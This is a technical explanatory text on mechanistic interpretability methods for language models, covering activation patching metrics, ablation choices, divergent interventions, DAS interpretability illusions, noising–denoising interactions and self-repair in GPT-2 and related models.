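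Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the two Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small by replacing the second "John" in each IOI sentence with "Mary". This lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, here below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they would have missed it. When they used three unrelated names instead, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005, and they could not detect either head by probability, though they still could by logit difference.

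The measure can change where a behaviour seems to be located. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, on prompts about landmarks and other facts. The effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.33 times the effects at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

The logit difference can also produce false positives. In the landmark example, the corrupted run favours "Rome", with a logit difference of −1. A patch that broke the model, leaving both cities equally likely, would raise this to 0 and earn a recovery score of 0.25 without restoring anything about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this. KL divergence avoids this error because it penalises any departure from the clean run, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task.

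Accuracy shows an effect only when the model's answer changes. Most behaviours depend on many components that each contribute a little, so accuracy can miss important ones, or attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is more useful at the end of an investigation, for testing whether a finished explanation accounts for the model's answers. They advise computing several measures, which takes little extra work once the runs are done, and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ.

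### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching in activity from the Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", shows where the model represents the language, while patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark.

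Patching activity from one prompt into another doesn't find components that handle what the prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these will find components that deal with the two people, but not a component that makes the answer a country, because both answers are countries.

The choice of replacement prompt also changes the result in the IOI task. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching individual heads found only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and the original "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three. Both prompts are valid, but a researcher who used only the first might conclude that the other two heads don't matter.

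Some studies avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. This is less reliable than swapping tokens. On clean IOI sentences, the Name Mover Heads give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing "John" with "Mary" preserves this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise splits the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean activity of the S-Inhibition Heads recovers all of the logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise seems to have broken other parts of the mechanism. It also made a Duplicate Token Head appear to hurt performance, although that head normally helps. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens whenever a suitable swap exists.

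### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

A researcher who only wants to disable a component doesn't need a second prompt. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 9 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and 11 when it comes second. There are several ways to ablate it:

- *Zero ablation* sets it to 0. Most of this change removes a constant of about 10, which carries no information about the names.
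- *Mean ablation* sets it to 10. The constant stays, but the neuron no longer distinguishes the two kinds of sentence.
- *Resample ablation* takes the value from a random sentence in the task. This will be 9 or 11, so about half the time nothing changes.
- *Counterfactual ablation* takes the value from a matched prompt, for example the same sentence with the first two names in the opposite order. This always changes 9 to 11 or 11 to 9, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

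Zero ablation, which sets a component's activity to zero, shows whether the network relies on anything from the component. It is misleading if the researcher wants to know what information the component carries, because later layers may depend only on the part of its output that is the same for every input.

Mean ablation fixes that problem, but the mean may be a value that the component never takes. Suppose another neuron is 10 on one sentence in ten and 0 on the others, and later layers treat any positive value as a sign that a name is repeated. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation falsely signals a repeated name on nine sentences out of ten. Setting the neuron to 0 would cause a mistake on only one in ten.

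Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish these two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input. Spoofing happens when the replacement introduces false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive contradictory signals. The false alarms in the last example are spoofing. A component's importance should reflect only deletion, but every measurement mixes the two.

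Resample ablation also causes spoofing, because the borrowed value is correct for a different sentence and can contradict the rest of the current one. Counterfactual ablation reduces these contradictions by borrowing the value from a nearly identical prompt. However, somebody has to write the matched prompts, and for many behaviours it isn't clear what a good match would be. The borrowed value may still carry information that the two prompts share.

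Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least harm. If $M_A(x,a)$ is the network's output on input $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the ordinary output and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of their losses, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. If some other constant or random value does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must be spoofing, because both remove all the information about the input.

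The constant that replaced a component's activity was found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small was then ablated on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and the resulting losses were compared. The matched prompts used different names.

| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this one's (median) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
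|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, the replacement value causes most of the damage from zero, mean and resample ablation. The choice of replacement also changes how components rank, and the optimal constant gives the ranking closest to the one from matched prompts.

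The optimal constant has drawbacks too. It has to be trained separately for each component, and it is optimal only for a particular task and loss. It may be a value that the component never takes. It also can't remove spoofing completely if every possible value conveys information to later layers.

### Twelve neurons that pass the usual control

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case in which a common check on ablation results is not enough. In this check, researchers ablate the same number of random components, and the original result seems solid if the chosen components matter and the random ones don't.

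Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz searched two layers for MLP neurons whose removal lowered the margin, selected twelve, and set them to zero at the last token of the prompt.

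This lowered the margin by 27% (95% interval 26% to 30%). Zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect. The result held up in other ways too:

- Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and the neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99).
- Subsets that had large effects on one wording of a question also had large effects on other wordings, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.
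- The neurons selected on the original questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones, while random neurons again did almost nothing.

Yavuz then replaced the twelve neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% or less. This held whether the other question had the same correct letter or a different one. Replacing the activations with their average over other capital questions had no effect either.

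This happened because the activations hardly vary. Their median size was 2.53, and a neuron's activation on one question typically differed from its average on the others by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, whereas swapping in values from another question left that signal almost unchanged. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz exchanged the two options. That would be surprising if the neuron carried information about a particular city.

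So the model needs these neurons to answer confidently, but there is no evidence that they help it identify Paris as the capital of France. They may carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format. The experiment couldn't detect this because every replacement value came from another capital question. Using values from a different kind of task might reveal it.

The study is small, with one model and one random draw of control neurons per question, but the main result doesn't depend on subtle statistics. The random-neuron control rules out the possibility that disabling any twelve neurons would have the same effect, but it can't show what information the selected neurons carry. Replacing neurons' activity with values from other questions can show this, and it disrupted the answers in Yavuz's second study, which used questions that take two steps of reasoning.

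### Activity the network never produces

Combining real activations, like using zeros or averages, can give a component values it never normally takes. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from the first point and the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that trying enough combinations will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the neurons.

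Interventions can produce divergent activations, which differ from those the network normally produces. Three common methods have done so in tests: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them (a combination of learned features), and a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). In each case, the altered activations were further from the network's normal ones than two samples of normal activations were from each other.

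Divergence can be harmless if later layers don't respond to it. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons' activity, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't affect that layer, however unusual the resulting values are. The change is therefore harmless when testing a claim about what the layer computes, but it may matter for a claim about how one of the two neurons contributes. A researcher may also make such a change on purpose, to test whether later layers ignore it.

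Other divergent activations produce the predicted result by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs to a layer of three units:

- Unit 1 is $0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5$.
- Unit 2 is $h_2 - 0.5$.
- Unit 3 is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$.

Each unit outputs 0 if its value would be negative. The network's score is the sum of the three units' outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two normal activations. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes' activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

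| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations produce class A, but in the fifth row the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every normal activation. Moving this activation to the nearest point between the two normal A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), reduces the score to 0. The intervention therefore shows that the network can be made to output A, but not how it normally does so.

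An abnormal route may also have consequences that a test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, C. The altered network still answers A as predicted in some contexts, but in others it answers C, which the context would not normally be enough to produce. Ruling this out would mean testing every context, which isn't feasible for a real model.

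One proposed way to reduce divergence is to add a penalty to the training of DAS. When a swap should produce a state with certain values of the algorithm's variables, the procedure averages normal activations that have those values. The penalty is larger the further the altered activation is from that average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty used by itself reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting alignment worked better on classes not seen in training.

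The penalty only partly solves the problem. It discourages harmless divergence as much as harmful divergence, and an intervention that stays close to normal activity can still turn on units that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from normal, testing it in several contexts, and checking whether it turns on normally silent units.

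### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

The risk is greater when researchers search for a direction to patch, because the search may find an abnormal route that gives the desired result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

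The number $x$ reaches the output through $h_3$. The first neuron also holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead replaces the sum $h_1 + h_2$ with the source's value, 5, and keeps the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at the base's value, 1. This makes $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, while $h_3$ stays at 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also gives the correct output, even though the network normally uses neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$. It uses the variation in the disconnected neuron, $h_1$, to activate the dormant one, $h_2$.

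MLP layers in a transformer have many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands its input to 3,072 hidden neurons and then compresses them to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in one of these layers that records which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence. They chose an MLP between the S-Inhibition Heads, which send this information, and the Name Mover Heads, which use it. Earlier work had found no significant role for that MLP. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream at the same depth.

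They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. This patching should make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a 100% fall in logit difference would leave the two names equally likely on average.

| Patched activity | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
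| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on its disconnected part, which cannot affect the output in normal use, and patching the whole layer makes the original answer slightly more likely. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks, where the disconnected part is the one that the Name Mover Heads don't read when deciding where to attend. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that the residual stream is safer because everything written at a token's position passes through it, so the information cannot bypass the patch.

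Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part of $h_3$ and patching what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, although everyone agrees that $h_3$ is the right neuron.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because removing part of a direction shortens it and the calculation doesn't correct for that. If we restore the original length, as the code for the original experiments did, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output. So the copying network is a poor test of the solution, though it illustrates the problem well.

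Their objection to the language-model results is stronger. The model gets 91.6% of answers right, so they consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in logit difference needn't mean much, since a model that goes from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence in an answer has lost half of its logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components share the job in the IOI circuit, so one that accounts for half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

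Makelov and colleagues also report the effect for factual recall, such as making a model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". Wu and colleagues point out that these directions were trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction that only returns the source's answer would pass this test, so there is no reason to expect it to work on other facts.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. With their own version of DAS, Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The groups disagree about whether to call the patching result an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard it as a discovery about how networks represent information, because activity normally varies in directions that later layers ignore.

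For a claim about how the network normally works, the result of patching the whole component matters more than the label. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the effect probably comes from a combination of values that doesn't occur in normal runs. The component may instead contain two signals that normally cancel out, only one of which changes when the direction is patched. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP between two components that communicate.

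### Which replacement tests which claim

| Claim | Replacement | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on some activity here, even if it is constant | Zero | Try the mean as well. If it does no damage, the component may only supply a constant |
| The network needs this component's information about the input | The optimal constant, or the mean as a cheaper substitute | Check that the value is close to ones the component normally takes |
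| The component carries information that varies between inputs in this task | Its value on other inputs from the task | Do the same to random components in the same layers |
| The component carries one particular property | Its value on a matched prompt that differs only in that property | Use noising to see if the network needs it, and denoising to see if it is enough |
| One direction in the component carries the property | That direction's value on a matched prompt | Patch the whole component, and repeat without the disconnected part |
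| Adding a vector controls the behaviour | The vector that will be used in practice | Test other contexts, where the same vector may have different effects |

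## Measuring one component when components interact

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, the effect of patching a component depends on the rest of the network. When a researcher patches one head in GPT-2 small, the other 143 heads still process either the clean or the corrupted prompt, and later layers combine their output with the patched head's. Patching the same head can therefore have a large effect on the corrupted run and almost none on the clean run.

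### What a single patch estimates

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component. $Y(a)$ is the output of the clean run, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output of the same run with the component's activation replaced by its activation on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow three quantities from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

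The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what the clean run loses when the component is corrupted, which is what noising measures:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what the corrupted run gains when the component is restored, which is what denoising measures:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The interaction (INT) is the difference between them, so that NIE = PIE + INT:

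$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

INT is positive if the component contributes more when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt, and negative if it contributes less. Interaction is always possible in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers process the sum of that information and the component's output.

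The names differ between papers. In 2001, Judea Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that denoising measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the PIE, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The word "pure" is a little misleading, since the PIE also depends on the rest of the network, in its corrupted state. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" would swap the NIE and PIE and reverse their signs.

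Logic gates show how much the two can differ. Suppose components A and B are both active on the clean prompt and both inactive on the corrupted one, and we patch only A. In the last column, each active component adds 0.5 to the output.

| | Either is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
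| Corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIE (noising) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| PIE (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| INT | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR case, noising either A or B alone has no effect because the other is still active. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither matters. Denoising fails in the same way in the AND case. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that redundant heads in a transformer behave roughly like an OR gate, and that a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate.

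### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a corrupted version containing three unrelated names. The quantities differ most clearly for L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the Name Mover Heads. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294.

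| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
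| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The S-Inhibition Head L8H6 ranks first by NIE but 133rd by PIE. This makes sense because L8H6 steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name instead of supplying the answer. The corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring L8H6 there leaves the Name Mover Heads with no correct name to copy. By contrast, the clean output of L9H9 already favours "Mary", so it has an effect wherever a researcher patches it in.

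The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the top 26 by PIE include 14. The top 26 by NIE leave out L9H6, which appears to harm performance, and the backup head L9H0, which ranks 12th by PIE but 128th by NIE. Three other backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank fourth to sixth by PIE but between 15th and 21st by NIE. The top 26 by PIE leave out eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, all of which are in the top 26 by NIE.

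Some of these omissions come from ranking heads by signed effect. L9H6 and the two Negative Name Mover Heads have large negative NIEs, so a ranking by absolute size would include them. Ranking PIEs by absolute size would still omit the Duplicate Token Heads, because most of their PIEs are close to zero.

The two rankings agree much better on some tasks than on others. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.919 for IOI with the two names swapped, 0.603 for a gender-bias task, 0.509 for IOI with unrelated names, and 0.513 for Greater-Than, where the model must complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In larger models, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for Greater-Than (GPT-2 XL).

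High agreement doesn't mean that the prompts are better. With swapped names, none of the four Induction Heads ranks in the top 26 by NIE, although one of them, L5H5, ranks second with unrelated names. Swapping the names preserves the repetition that these heads help to detect, so patching them changes little.

### Distance and curvature

A small calculation shows why similar prompts produce less interaction. Suppose the component adds $m$ to the residual stream, the rest of the network adds $b$, and later layers output $(m+b)^2$. Both $m$ and $b$ are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean run gives 4, each patched run gives 1, and the corrupted run gives 0, so the NIE is 3, the PIE is 1 and INT is 2. If the clean values were 0.5, closer to the corrupted values, INT would be 0.5.

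Now suppose the later layers output $3(m+b)+2$. The four results are 8, 5, 5 and 2, so the NIE and PIE are both 3 and INT is 0. INT stays at 0 however far apart the prompts are, because this function is affine, meaning it only multiplies by constants and adds. The component's contribution to the output therefore doesn't depend on what else is in the sum.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

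$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_B$ is the same difference for everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later layers between the four runs. INT is zero if either difference is zero or if the later layers are affine over that region. If the curvature is roughly constant, halving one difference halves INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and INT grew approximately in proportion to the distance.

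This also explains why networks compiled with Tracr are an easy test. Each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction arises only when an operation combines the patched component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. A method that ranks components by single patches can therefore do well on compiled networks but miss redundant heads in GPT-2. These results cover only the compiled programs, not the trained networks that Gupta and colleagues built to be more realistic.

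### Patching several heads at once

Researchers usually measure heads separately and then draw conclusions about a group. If they patch A and B together, the joint effect is

$$\text{NIE}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B),$$

where xINT is the cross-interaction between the two. In the OR example, each NIE is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so xINT is +1. A positive cross-interaction is therefore a sign of redundancy, whereas for a single component's INT it is the negative sign that suggests redundancy. Larger groups have a term for every subset of two or more components, and 26 heads have about 67 million such subsets.

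The combined effect of these terms can be large. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain the result. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. If the effects added up, ablating all the heads would have lowered it by 6.19. The cross-interaction of −2.52 accounts for the gap between 6.19 and the measured 3.68, apart from rounding.

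The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is removed. A single importance score for these heads would not show this change.

Pairs of heads are easier to interpret. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head have negative cross-interactions, as we'd expect if the S-Inhibition Heads depend on information from the others. In the Greater-Than task, the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 are redundant with each other. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops.

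### Overdetermination and preemption

In a standard philosophical example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and either would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that ablating one component at a time applies the same definition of a cause, so it misses components when each is enough to produce the effect without the others.

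Preemption occurs when one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Mueller regards backup heads as a case of preemption, because they contribute little until another head stops working. Mueller also thinks that single ablations will find the first cause but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, removing the first cause wouldn't change the output either.

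Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the redundant components that a fast search misses would not be a random sample, which makes it harder to accept those misses in exchange for speed. However, Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was already well documented. When several components have similar effects, the effects often add up, and single patches can detect each one.

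### Self-repair after ablation

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and could encourage it to develop spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that models can compensate for missing components even without dropout in training. They ablated layers of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and late MLPs that normally lower that answer's logit lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

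Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar behaviour for single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it. If a head's output adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so this step amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

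In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the components that seem to repair the damage were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of whatever the head writes. Together they contribute 1.2. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by 1.2 instead of 3. The network appears to have made up 1.8 of the loss, although the neuron followed the same rule throughout.

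To test this idea, the researchers asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, and vice versa, and measured how much later components contributed at each step. The contributions changed in close to a straight line, whereas those of a backup that switches on after damage should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

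This is good evidence against a sudden switch for those components, but weaker evidence that self-repair always works this way. The main experiment covers only one task and only components whose output favours or suppresses words about truth and falsehood. Three of the ten IOI heads didn't follow the rule.

A constant counterweight also can't explain the gap between noising and denoising. In the example, restoring the head in a corrupted run would raise the logit difference by 1.2, the same amount that ablating it removes, so INT is 0. L9H9's INT of −2.281 requires something that responds differently to the two prompts. The Negative Name Mover Heads may partly explain this. They attend to a name in the sentence and make the model less likely to predict it, but "Mary" doesn't appear in the corrupted sentence, so they are less able to oppose L9H9 there.

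### Ablating groups

The most direct remedy is to ablate components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and in a large model even the pairs are too many to test. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this work by ablating groups that they already suspected of doing the same job. A greedy search, which adds components one at a time by their single effects, may never find the right group. Several groups may also be interchangeable.

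*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests each head outside a known set twice, once with the set in place and once with it removed. A head whose effect grows when the set is removed is a candidate backup. The paper starts with GPT-2's three Name Mover Heads. Removing them lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, but removing the eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two groups' separate effects.

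Gong and colleagues' score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, where 50% is chance. With 141 candidates, the procedure needs only 284 evaluations of the model. But the researcher has to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%. The method also worked less well outside this circuit. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

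Researchers can also disagree about whether a head is a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave like Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads were working. Another backup head, L11H2, went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the logit difference, while Gong and colleagues scored changes in the model's predictions for all tokens, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

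### Combining noising with denoising

Running both noising and denoising patches identifies the components of OR gates and AND gates without testing every group. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply this method to the connections between components. They assign a connection to an AND gate if it matters only under noising, to an OR gate if it matters only under denoising, and to an additive "ADDER" gate if it matters under both. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

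They then compared circuits with equal numbers of connections in GPT-2 small. Removing a circuit found with both methods damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less of the mechanism. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well on their own.

Combining noising and denoising requires roughly twice as many patches as using one alone. The labels also depend on how many connections the researcher keeps from each search. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates. The scheme doesn't cover other kinds of interaction, such as an output that appears when exactly one of two components is active.

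More seriously, neither method finds a backup component that is inactive in both ordinary runs, because patching it replaces one inactive value with another. Mueller suggests forcing inactive components to high values and checking whether the behaviour appears. That would expose such a backup, but it may also produce activity that never occurs in normal use, with the risks that Grant and colleagues describe.

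### Reporting the interaction as a finding

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting INT, as epidemiologists do. Their example is a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful result.

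A researcher who has run both noising and denoising can calculate INT without any further runs. Running both on every head in GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs for each pair of prompts, compared with 144 for either one alone. Calculating INT also requires a real corrupted prompt. Mean ablation won't work because no input produces the average activation, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the component.

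INT is harder to interpret than to calculate because it combines a component's interactions with everything else in the network, and quite different roles can give it the same sign. The Induction Heads help the model find the answer and the Negative Name Mover Heads work against it, yet both have positive INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their INT values because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. For a new task, INT can show that a ranking depends on the prompts and suggest which groups to ablate next.

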